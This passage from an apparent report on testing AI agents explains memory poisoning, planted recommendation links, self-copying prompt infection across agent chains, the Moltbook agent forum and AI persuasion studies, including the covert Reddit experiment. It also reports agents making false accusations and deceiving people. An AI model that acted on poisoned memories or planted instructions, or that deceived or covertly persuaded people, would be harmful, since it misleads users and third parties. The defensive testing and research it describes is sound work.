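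The researchers looked for weaknesses and reported no failure rates. Their agents had more freedom than a careful operator would allow, including the ability to rewrite their own instructions. The false alarm, the constitution and the guilt campaign all involved Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5. These cases don't show that the Claude agents would have resisted, because the researchers didn't run the same attacks on every agent.

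### How memory poisoning works

The breeder can poison the beekeepers' agent's memory with one forum post:

1. In a thread about queen bees, the breeder mentions that inspectors found disease in a competitor's colonies. The model later generates its notes, and one of them records the story. Nobody has to ask for this. OpenClaw, for example, automatically prompts the model to save important information before it compresses a long conversation.
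2. Three weeks later, another member asks where to buy a queen. The software searches the memory for related notes and adds the closest matches to the model's input.
3. The model generates a reply that warns the member against the competitor.

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) names these stages writing, retrieval and utilisation, and measures each separately because an attack can fail at any of them. For instance, a summary may leave out the false part, or the note may never match a later question.

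The agent relies on the note later partly because the note can lose the record of who supplied it. "A new member says that inspectors found disease" may be shortened to "inspectors found disease" and stored alongside notes the secretary wrote. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) observes that agents retrieve long-term entries without verifying their origin. Its attacks on two agents succeeded 50.46% of the time on average, and existing defences against prompt injection did not solve the problem.

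*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a poisoned entry as having no effect until an ordinary request retrieves it. By then, the breeder may have deleted the post and closed the account. The log for that day would contain only an ordinary question, a note from the agent's own memory and a relevant answer. Banning the breeder would not remove the entry, and an investigator would have to search weeks of records to find the cause.

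The delay also gives one post many chances to do harm. Let *w* be the chance that the agent writes the story down, *r* the chance that a later question retrieves it, and *u* the chance that the retrieved note changes the reply. If the note stays in memory and the questions are independent, the chance that at least one of the next *k* replies repeats the story is

*w* × (1 − (1 − *r* × *u*)ᵏ)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *w* is 90%, *r* is 2% and *u* is 70%. The chance that the next reply repeats the story is only about 1.3%, but the chance that at least one of the next 200 does is about 85%. The second figure assumes that questions are independent, which real ones aren't, since most people want queens in spring. Even so, a test that checks only the next reply will miss most of the danger.

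Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, used documents, web pages and code repositories to make assistants store invented facts about their users. The assistants stored them up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi K2.6. Once an assistant had retrieved such a memory, it took the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. Multiplying the storage and action rates would overstate the attack's overall success, because the assistant must also retrieve the memory. Both rates are still far higher than the 0.3% success rate that Chen and colleagues found for hidden instructions to search agents. The tests are very different, but one plausible reason for the gap is that saving a note about a user looks routine.

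*MemPoison* (2026) found that screening notes as the agent writes them is much less effective against attacks that go beyond planting a plain falsehood, such as combinations of entries or entries that take effect only in a particular context. *MemoryDojo* (2026), which follows planted material over many sessions, found that attack success varies substantially between memory systems, so changing the memory software is another reason to repeat the test.

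### Links that plant recommendations

Ordinary businesses already try to plant memories in AI assistants to market themselves. Microsoft (2026) reported on February 10 that its researchers had examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a lasting recommendation. Many were embedded in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

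This differs from an instruction hidden in a web page because the words arrive as the user's own request. Training a model to favour its user over a web page therefore offers no obvious protection. The user, who wanted a summary, may never notice the second half of the request.

All the companies were real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and one sold security products. Ready-made tools for building such buttons are freely available. Microsoft also noted that many of the sites had comment sections, so an assistant that has stored a site as authoritative might give extra weight to strangers' comments there.

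These figures count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many succeeded. It found that results varied between assistants and over time, and that several earlier attacks no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. A recommendation planted in a private chatbot misleads only the person who clicked the link. But if the secretary clicked such a link while signed in to an agent that posts for the association, the recommendation could reach every member.

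### Harassment with a hostile history

A memory can change how an agent behaves as well as the facts it uses. *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents* (Padhi, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to simulate conversations of up to ten turns between a harasser and a victim. In every condition, the harasser's prompt gave it that role and a goal. One condition also supplied an earlier abusive conversation as memory.

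| | Attack success without memory | Attack success with abusive memory | Refusals without memory | Refusals with abusive memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4% | 99.6% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 10.6% | 10.6% |

Gemini looked safer without the memory and was much worse with it, while Llama hardly changed. The paper's remark that memory alone makes only a marginal difference is true of Llama but not of Gemini. The models also changed in opposite directions over the course of a conversation, which a one-turn test would have missed. In the runs with memory or a planning prompt, the share of turns in which Llama used insults fell from about 41% on the first turn to 13% on the fifth, while Gemini's rose from about 48% to 73%.

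Fine-tuning on abusive conversations raised the success rate to about 95% or more for both models, but only someone who can retrain the model can do that. The memory result is also little evidence of what outsiders could do, because the researchers put the abusive conversation directly into the standing instructions. The agent didn't have to save it to memory or retrieve it, and already had orders to harass. Both models are now old, and the results mainly show that a model's behaviour without memory is a poor predictor of its behaviour with memory.

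### Running the test

The tests should use the same kind of replica forum as the tests with planted pages, but with several accounts of different standing. Each account makes the same three requests. For the beekeepers, the right results would be:

| Account | Answer a question about queens | Post a disease alert to all members | Store a standing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secretary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
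| A long-standing member | Yes | No, but tell the secretary | No |
| A new member | Yes | No | No |
| A new member using the secretary's display name | Yes | No | No |

The secretary's row is there to identify an agent that refuses everyone. The impostor should try both a channel where the agent has already interacted with the account and a new private one, since Ash passed the first test and failed the second. Some accounts should keep pressing for about ten rounds, using complaints, urgency and claims of permission. *Harness-MU* (2026) proposes giving each user of a shared agent a fixed authority level. An operator using such a system should check that nothing written in the conversation can change those levels.

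For the memory test, the tester plants a false story from one account and closes the session. The agent should then do ordinary work for several days, or at least long enough to summarise its notes once. The tester next uses a second account to ask a question that the story might affect, which shows whether one person's entries reach another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which an assistant disclosed one user's entries to another because the memory was pooled. Separating the store by user, filtering entries by owner or checking ownership after retrieval could each block this.

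The tester should record whether the agent stored, retrieved and published the false story. It is also worth planting a rule that favours one supplier, and a link to a document that changes after the agent has saved it. As with planted pages, the comparison is with matching runs in which nothing is planted.

Finally, the tester deletes the entry and asks the question again in a new session. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent disparages the competitor in 1 of 50 clean runs, 30 of 50 after the entry is planted and 9 of 50 after it is deleted. Some of the planted content has survived, probably in a summary or a daily log that repeats the original note. *Always-On Agents* reports that researchers studying shared memory rarely check whether a deletion has reached every copy. Ash's memory files no longer contained the names it had promised to delete, but its current conversation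 still did, so it could recognise a researcher it claimed to have forgotten.

The beekeepers' agent also reads its own replies on the forum. If it has already published the breeder's story in one of them, it can save the accusation again, this time attributed to the association.

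## Testing what happens when agents read one another

Once the beekeepers' agent publishes the story about the competitor's diseased bees, other organisations' agents can read it. A shopping agent might find it in a search, and an agent that compiles a regional newsletter might include it in a round-up. The rival breeder would then mislead people through agents that never opened the original post.

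A message can pass between agents in two ways. It may contain an instruction to copy itself into whatever the agent writes next, a self-spreading form of indirect prompt injection. Or it may be an ordinary false claim that each agent summarises and repeats while doing a legitimate task. Tests of single agents suggest that false claims are the bigger worry, because current models ignore most hidden instructions. Research on groups of agents, however, began with self-copying instructions.

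### Instructions that copy themselves

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) introduced this idea for groups of cooperating agents. In the attack, a web page, PDF or email contains instructions for the agent to drop its task, a job for each type of agent, and an instruction to reproduce the whole text in the output. The next agent receives that output as a message from a fellow agent and does the same. The last agent doesn't copy the text, so the user sees only the result, such as a false claim or a malicious link.

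The tests used chains of agents in which one read documents and the others planned, summarised, edited and wrote. When each agent saw only its predecessor's messages, an attack without the copying step rarely got past the second agent. When an attack on GPT-4o got through, the model copied the text more completely than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did, which made it better at spreading the attack.

In another test, 10 to 50 simulated townspeople chatted in random pairs, and one of them began with the attack in its standing instructions. In the town of 50, every agent carried the attack after about 11 rounds, but only when its text also inflated the score that the memory software used to choose which notes to retrieve. Without the inflated score, the number of carriers soon fell to zero.

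Whether such a message spreads depends on how many agents read each carrier's output, *k*, and on the chance that a reader becomes a carrier, *p*. Each carrier creates *k* × *p* new carriers on average, so the message spreads if *k* × *p* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. If *p* is 16%, seven readers per carrier are enough for the message to spread. If 2,000 agents read each post on a public forum, a *p* of 0.1% is enough, at least until most readers already carry the message. In a line of agents, where each has only one reader, the chance that the message survives *h* handovers is *p*ʰ, which is about 3% for five handovers if *p* is 50%.

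These formulas treat the message as fixed, but agents reword what they pass on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied chains of up to ten handovers between agents that met briefly and then lost everything except their saved files. The researchers used a language model to generate many versions of each message and kept those that spread best. Some messages kept spreading but lost their content. One that promoted American dominance became a note about the agents' dependence on Linux computers. Messages kept their meaning better when they included an instruction to copy them word for word.

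The same researchers planted messages in a team of six coding agents. One that advocated AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless messages, such as one about loving whales, spread more widely. A brief warning in the standing instructions made agents almost immune. The warning about planted web pages in Bi and colleagues' tests was far less effective, probably because a false product review looks like any other review, whereas a message with instructions to copy it is easy to recognise. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited".

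*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports much wider spread, even among personal assistants that never communicate directly. The attack spreads through documents their users exchange. An assistant reads a report containing a malicious instruction, stores the instruction in its memory and puts it into a later document, which someone else's assistant reads. In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and survived up to eight handovers.

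However, this attack depended on a service run by the attacker. Assistants that followed the planted instruction sent each new document to the service, which inserted a fresh copy of the full attack. That solved the rewording problem, but it works only if assistants may send documents to unknown sites. An operator who blocks such traffic leaves only the version that relies on the assistants' own copying, which gets weaker with every handover. The researchers also tuned the text separately for each model.

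Changing the software around the models can also help. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 attack routes on a system of six cooperating agents and found that four changes to the system's design cut the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

### Claims that each agent repeats

A false claim can do harm even after agents reword it. Suppose the newsletter's agent writes that a county association has reported disease at a breeder. An agent that maintains a buying guide reads both the forum and the newsletter and treats them as two sources. The beekeepers' agent later finds the guide, which seems to confirm its own mistake. Only the rival breeder set out to deceive anyone. If the association deletes its post, the claim remains in the newsletter and the guide.

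In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) tested several parts of this process. Synthetic social engineering is Boots's term for deliberately misleading communication that exploits an AI agent's responses to social cues, such as apparent expertise or agreement. Twelve agents prepared short briefs about a fictional event or a stock of supplies. Three did research, three checked claims, three published reports, and three acted as coordinators and made the final decisions. All ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. A separate agent instructed to mislead supplied the first reports. A trusted program held the real records and permissions, so Boots could tell when an agent had marked a claim as verified without evidence.

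The study has 1,080 units, ranging from one agent's decision to the work of all twelve. Its main comparisons were:

| What Boots changed | What Boots counted | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several publishers, not one, presented three reports based on the same false claim | Claims marked as verified without support | 45 of 60 (75.0%) | 47 of 60 (78.3%) |
| Agents could publish reports as well as pass them on privately | Later agents that broke a rule on evidence or permission | 132 of 330 (40.0%) | 132 of 330 (40.0%) |
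| Agents lost their conversation history after a correction | Correct, supported decisions | 62 of 120 (51.7%) | 57 of 120 (47.5%) |
| The correction named the reports that had reused the false source | Decisions that were still invalid | 52 of 360 (14.4%) | 29 of 360 (8.1%) |

Only the improvement from naming the dependent reports was statistically clear once Boots had adjusted for the number of comparisons.

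The number of publishers made almost no difference, but this is weak evidence that agents resist apparent agreement. On event briefs, agents accepted the false claim every time even with one publisher, so adding publishers couldn't raise the rate. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that each additional source made their search agent easier to mislead. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues varied the number of sources, while Boots always supplied three reports and varied only how many publishers they came from.

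Allowing publication didn't spread the errors further, probably because the agents were already sharing their work privately. But 21 of the 90 public reports contained wrong values that an agent had marked as verified, and any later reader could reuse them.

The result on corrections is the most useful one for an operator. When the notice listed the dependent reports, agents repaired 36 of 63 faulty reports, compared with 16 when it named only the original source. All twelve agents received a notice in both conditions, so the gain didn't come from telling more of them. The longer notices also gave the agents more relevant text, which may explain part of the gain, and 27 reports still stayed wrong. The beekeepers' association should likewise name the newsletter and the buying guide in its retraction and send it to the people who run them.

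After a misleading start, the coordinators asked to take an unapproved action at all 90 opportunities, whichever kind of correction they had received. Reminding them of their actual permissions didn't help. An external gateway, a program that checked each request against the real permissions, blocked every unapproved request.

### What one small model can and cannot show

Qwen3-4B has about four billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and is much smaller than the models behind most commercial agents. Its failures show that a false claim can survive in other agents' work after someone has corrected the source, but not how often this would happen with a leading model. A stronger model might reject more false claims at the start, or identify without help which reports depended on a bad source, in which case naming those reports would help less.

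The agents also made mistakes when nobody was deceiving them. Only 38 of the 70 trial runs without an attacker met the full standard for doing the task safely. Some of the failures after an attack would therefore have happened anyway, and the unapproved requests in particular can't simply be blamed on the false reports.

Twelve copies of one model are likely to miss the same errors, so a group of different models might catch more. The 1,080 units are weaker evidence than 1,080 independent ones would be, because they came from 60 starting situations in the test of publishers and 30 in each of the other tests. The comparison of corrections is still fairly sound, since the two conditions had the same starting errors and the same audience, but it needs repeating on larger models. The gateway's success depends least on the choice of model, because its check doesn't use one.

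### Moltbook, a forum for agents

Moltbook, where the agent Ash tried to post its false accusation, provides evidence from outside the laboratory. It opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum where agents post, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

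An OpenClaw agent joins Moltbook by installing a Moltbook skill. About every half hour, it downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, looking at recent posts and perhaps commenting or posting. An owner who wants to spread propaganda there can configure the agent to post it.

Three studies tried to measure how much of the content was manipulative. *When Agents Talk* (2026), by the company 10a Labs, classified posts from the first 17 days. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) collected 40 days of activity, including comments. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) looked for propaganda, particularly political propaganda.

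| Study | Items classified | What counted | Share found | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 posts | Covert pressure, false authority or urgency meant to steer beliefs or behaviour | 12.88% | Two linked accounts made 7,179 spam posts |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 394,221 posts and 2.1 million comments | Manipulative rhetoric, such as excessive flattery, appeals to fear or demands for obedience | 17.3% | Ten authors made 20.5% of all toxic, manipulative or malicious items |
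| Jose and colleagues | 673,127 posts | Deliberate use of rhetorical techniques to promote an agenda | 6.3%, including 1.0% that was political | Ten agents made 24% of the political propaganda |

Much of the spread in these figures comes from differences in definition. In the first two studies, a post could count as manipulative because of its tone, whereas Jose and colleagues also required an agenda. The broader label probably includes a good deal of role-play. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, it covered 38% of the items about agents' identity, memory and consciousness, a subject on which language models readily produce dramatic text. *When Agents Talk* acknowledges that its manipulative category may be too broad, and human reviewers disagreed with the software about that category more than about any other.

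All three studies classified posts by their wording, so none measured deception. They would probably have classified posts by the invented retired beekeeper, who calmly cites real trial results, as harmless.

Estimates of malicious content, such as scams and attempts to steal passwords, differ even though it should be easier to define. *When Agents Talk* put it at 1.48% of posts, while Zerhoudi and colleagues put it at 7.2% of posts and comments. The lower figure is more reliable for posts, because a security expert reviewed the posts that software had flagged. The higher figure came from software that gave each item the label of the most similar examples.

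Across these studies, a few accounts produced much of the worst content. The two linked accounts in *When Agents Talk* published 4,999 of their posts in a single minute on January 31. Only 1.5% of the agents in Jose and colleagues' data posted any political propaganda. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found a tight cluster of 14 accounts that all promoted the same cryptocurrency. A moderator could have removed much of this content by dealing with a handful of accounts, but voting on the forum didn't filter it out. The ten accounts with the most harmful items in Zerhoudi and colleagues' study received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

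Other agents showed little sign of joining in. Political propaganda posts drew about eight comments each, compared with seven for ordinary posts, and 69% of the comments on them were neither political nor propaganda. Political propaganda made up 6.6% of the comments on these posts, compared with 2.1% on ordinary posts. This difference may be because a few agents picked up the message, or only because political posts attract agents whose owners had already given them political views.

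### The exposed keys

During Moltbook's first few days, nobody could be sure who had written anything on the site. On January 31, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the database did not restrict what someone with that key could do. Anyone could read the login tokens of 1.5 million agents and use them to post or send messages as any of those agents, including the best-known ones.

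The site's first repairs protected the tokens but left the posts open to editing, which the researchers proved by changing a live post. An attacker could have put a false claim or a hidden instruction into a popular post that thousands of agents would read, under the name of an uninvolved agent. Moltbook finished the repairs about three hours after Wiz first contacted it. Another security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw independently, so others may have found it too.

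The database also linked the 1.5 million registered agents to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. People could post directly while posing as agents, so the content from those days is poor evidence of what agents do on their own.

### Alarming and deflationary readings

*When Agents Talk* warns that agents on the site are likely to come across hostile instructions during normal discussion, because malicious posts appear among ordinary ones about tools and trading. Some of the malicious posts told agents to install untrusted skills, run commands on their owners' computers or hand over their keys.

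The 1.48% share of malicious posts is the best support for this view. At a hypothetical rate of 20 posts every half hour, or 960 a day, an agent would read about 14 malicious posts a day on average, though real attacks come in bursts. In the exposure formula, *a* would then be about seven times the value assumed for the beekeepers' forum.

The skeptical view is that Moltbook was mostly spam and empty chatter, much of it driven by people. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, and that in 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply of its own. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Price and colleagues found that about 1% were mutual in the first twelve days, although they could see only direct comments on posts. The median account in their data was active for two and a half minutes.

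In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) asked whether Moltbook posts would harm future models trained on them. They trained a model on the posts, and its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training on the same amount of text from Reddit lowered the score almost as much, to 21.4%. They suggest that Moltbook is more of a "harmless slopocalypse", but warn of rarer dangers such as agents publishing their owners' passwords.

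These measurements make it unlikely that agents were persuading one another on a large scale through conversation. They are weaker evidence that the agents were unaffected, because an agent can read a post and save a claim from it without replying. None of the studies followed agents off the site to see whether they obeyed a malicious post or repeated a false claim to their owners. *When Agents Talk* states that it measured exposure and not its consequences.

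The best evidence that anything steered the agents comes from a change to Moltbook's own checklist. For weeks, the site's guidance had recommended upvoting good posts, with little effect. Around March 1, upvoting became an explicit step in the checklist, and the share of comments with upvotes rose by about a tenth. The new checklist also told agents not to post just because time had passed, and the number of posts per day fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616. Zerhoudi and colleagues had only a few days of data after this change. An earlier limit on new agents had an even larger effect, cutting their first-day activity by 88%.

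The deflationary view is therefore probably right about what agents on Moltbook did to one another, but the site had a lot of control over them. Anyone who could edit the checklist could have sent new instructions to tens of thousands of agents within about half an hour. If the beekeepers' secretary installed the Moltbook skill, the agent would gain a second set of standing instructions, written by people the association has never met.

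### A chain of test agents

An operator can test whether agents repeat one another by linking a few of them on a replica forum. One copy of the beekeepers' agent reads the forum, a newsletter agent reads its posts, and a buying-guide agent reads the newsletter. The tester plants the false story where only the first agent can see it. The three should ideally run on different models, since agents that read one another in real use would not all share one. A second set of runs should use a self-copying instruction instead of a story, with and without a warning in the standing instructions.

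The tester should record what happens at each handover, because the final result can fail to show where the problem lies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tester plants the story in 100 runs. The forum agent repeats it in 60, the newsletter in 30 of those and the buying guide in 24 of those. The story gets through all three steps in 24% of runs, but the rates at each step are 60%, 50% and 80%. The last step may have the highest rate because "a new member says" has turned into "the association reports" by then. To check this, the tester can repeat the runs with the original attribution restored before the guide reads the newsletter.

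The tester should also run a version in which the buying-guide agent reads both the forum and the newsletter, to see whether it describes them as independent sources. Finally, the tester retracts the story. In some runs the retraction corrects only the forum post, and in others it also names the newsletter and the guide. After every agent has had a chance to revise its own text, the tester compares how many of the three texts still contain the accusation in each kind of run.

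## Estimating the effect on people

The tests so far stop once an agent has published something. A false accusation on the beekeepers' forum harms the breeder only if people read it and then think or act differently. To estimate that harm, it helps to keep four quantities apart:

- **Volume** is the amount of content published.
- **Reach** is the number of people who see it.
- **Belief change** is the difference between what those people now think and what they would have thought without it.
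- **Behaviour change** is the same kind of difference in what they do, such as where they buy their queens.

The number of posts is the easiest measure to obtain and the least informative. Suppose the agent publishes 300 posts about the breeder, 40 members see at least one, six believe the accusation and four cancel orders. If the agent doubled its posts, the same 40 members might just see more of them. Behaviour also doesn't always reflect belief, since one of the four may doubt the accusation but buy elsewhere to be safe.

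### How far content spreads

Outside investigators can rarely measure a campaign's effect on beliefs. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, points out that they don't know what the operators wanted, usually find a campaign after it has begun, and can't separate its effect from everything else that shapes opinion. But a campaign can't influence a community without reaching it, so the scale measures how far content has spread from where the operators planted it. A "breakout" happens when people outside the operation carry the content into a new community.

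| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A 2017 Twitter campaign that accused Polish protesters of being fake |
| Two | Beyond the first community on one platform, or onto several platforms with no breakout | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Chinese network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
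| Four | Mainstream news media | An Iranian operation's false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | The Russian operation behind the Peruvian school hoax |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russian military intelligence's leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016, which led the party's chair to resign |

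The number of accounts doesn't affect where a campaign falls on the scale. The campaign against the Polish protesters produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes, but its activity fell back to zero within a couple of hours. Spamouflage Dragon had hundreds of accounts, but all the reactions to its posts came from other accounts in the network. A network like that can grow very large and still have almost no effect, because its posts reach no one outside it.

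An influence operation may have little effect if few real people see its content. As many as 126 million Facebook users could have seen posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election. However, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Twitter 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The agency did get some people to act when it secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston in May 2016, but fewer than a dozen came to one and about 60 to the other. Nimmo at first considered the rallies a success for the agency but later doubted it.

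A high category can overstate an operation's effect, since a politician may repeat its claim in a debate and persuade nobody. The scale can also understate harm. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits campaigns that need to go viral and misses those that work by building relationships. For example, the agent that deceived an Iranian activist's contacts reached only Category Two. Likewise, an accusation that never left the beekeepers' forum would be in Category One even if it ruined the breeder, whose customers may nearly all read that forum.

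Some operations may not be trying to change beliefs. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interview Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson. They tracked 11 invented stories about Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy that a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 spread, mostly through social media influencers. One was that Zelenskyy's wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together before, so the researchers could measure the story's spread by counting posts on X that contained both words. On average, a story made up about 8% of all discussion of Zelenskyy on X in the week after it appeared.

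Linvill argues that this can matter as much as changing minds, because politicians may mistake what people are talking about for what they believe. The 8% is good evidence that the campaign got attention, but weaker evidence that people agreed with it, since a post mocking the Cartier story also contains the word "Cartier".

### What makes a model persuasive

Belief change is easier to measure in an experiment, where researchers can compare people who talked to a persuasive model with similar people who didn't. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this with 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model, and rated it again. In the treatment group, the model had instructions to persuade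 them, and the chats lasted nine minutes on average.

An effect of ten points in such a study means that the average rating ended ten points higher than in the control group. It doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. The main comparisons were:

| What the researchers changed | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message from the same model | 2.9 (GPT-4o) and 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
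| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A prompt to give facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| A second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

Personalisation had the smallest effect, although it is what many people fear most. Much of the persuasion seems to have come from the number of factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

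The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One likely reason is that the second model chose replies only for their predicted effect on opinion, so it could choose a false reply over a less convincing true one. This inaccuracy is a serious drawback only for an honest campaign. Choosing replies this way also raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. A dishonest operator therefore doesn't need a leading company's model to be this persuasive.

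Other experiments from 2025, published in *Nature*, tested whether a chat could change which candidate people preferred. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026) that it can. StationLM's *The Persuasion Machine* (2026), a summary of the same conversation, puts the shift at 3 to 10 percentage points among voters who supported the other side. As with policy issues, the models persuaded mainly by presenting facts and evidence.

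### Against debaters, and for real petitions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared models with people in 18,978 conversations. Ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap only slightly.

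The AI did no better than the coached debaters once the researchers held it to human length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds over each, whereas the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. This matters for agents that post in public, because a comment under someone's photo of a hive has to be short. An agent there would lose much of the advantage that made the AI superhuman in this study, though it could still write to far more people than a debater could.

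The same research group also measured behaviour in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). The 14,779 participants, all British adults, each talked to a model about one of eight real petitions. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

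The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most petition signatures, and the two effects were not significantly correlated. Giving facts was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Changes in opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the petition, while extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. An operation could therefore get people to act without changing their beliefs, and a study that measured only beliefs would miss that effect.

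### Paid conversations and ordinary use

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, were paid, and usually spent several minutes on one subject, whereas someone scrolling through a forum may glance at a post for two seconds. Even the 200-word messages in the 2025 study, which moved opinions by about 7 points, went to people who were being paid to read them.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much of this effect remains in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal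 chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers differ), while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved the result by 21 percentage points and the stealth version by about 1, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

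Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. Only 60% of the stealth group ever saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to encourage it. Being in that group raised a person's chance of getting at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by this share gives an estimate for the people the persuasion actually reached:

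0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

That is still only about a fifth of 0.36. Rarity therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the roughly tenfold gap between the two methods, and the weakness of each exposure accounts for a factor of about five. The secret mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open chat. Some of their effect may also have faded before the final survey.

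Unlike the chatbot in this study, an agent on a public forum doesn't have to wait for its subject to come up, because it can search for threads where people are already discussing it. It can also pose as a fellow beekeeper, which the chatbot did not do. But it would usually have to rely on passing remarks, which were the larger part of the chatbot's difficulty. Participants in the stealth group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, though they knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material.

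### The covert experiment on Reddit

The closest thing to a field test of AI posting under false identities took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue with it. Users can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there without telling anyone.

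The Decoder reports that the AI produced 1,783 comments, some with invented identities and personal stories. The most successful version tailored its arguments to the person who had posted, and 18% of its attempts changed that person's view. According to iAfrica, a draft of the findings said the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The researchers wrote that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

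None of the people involved had consented. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* quotes an instruction that falsely told the AI they had, and told it not to worry about ethics or privacy. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. The university's ethics committee formally warned the project's leader but rated the risks as minimal. The researchers argued that the subject's importance justified the experiment. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) notes that the university stood by its approval of the study. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer called the work "deeply wrong" and announced legal action, and that the university then said the researchers would not publish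 their results.

Other researchers therefore have little more than a draft summary to go on, and its headline figure has several weaknesses:

- People on this forum have asked to hear arguments against their views. Few readers of an ordinary forum have.
- The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they left out posts that were later deleted. If people tended to delete posts after an annoying exchange, the 18% is too high.
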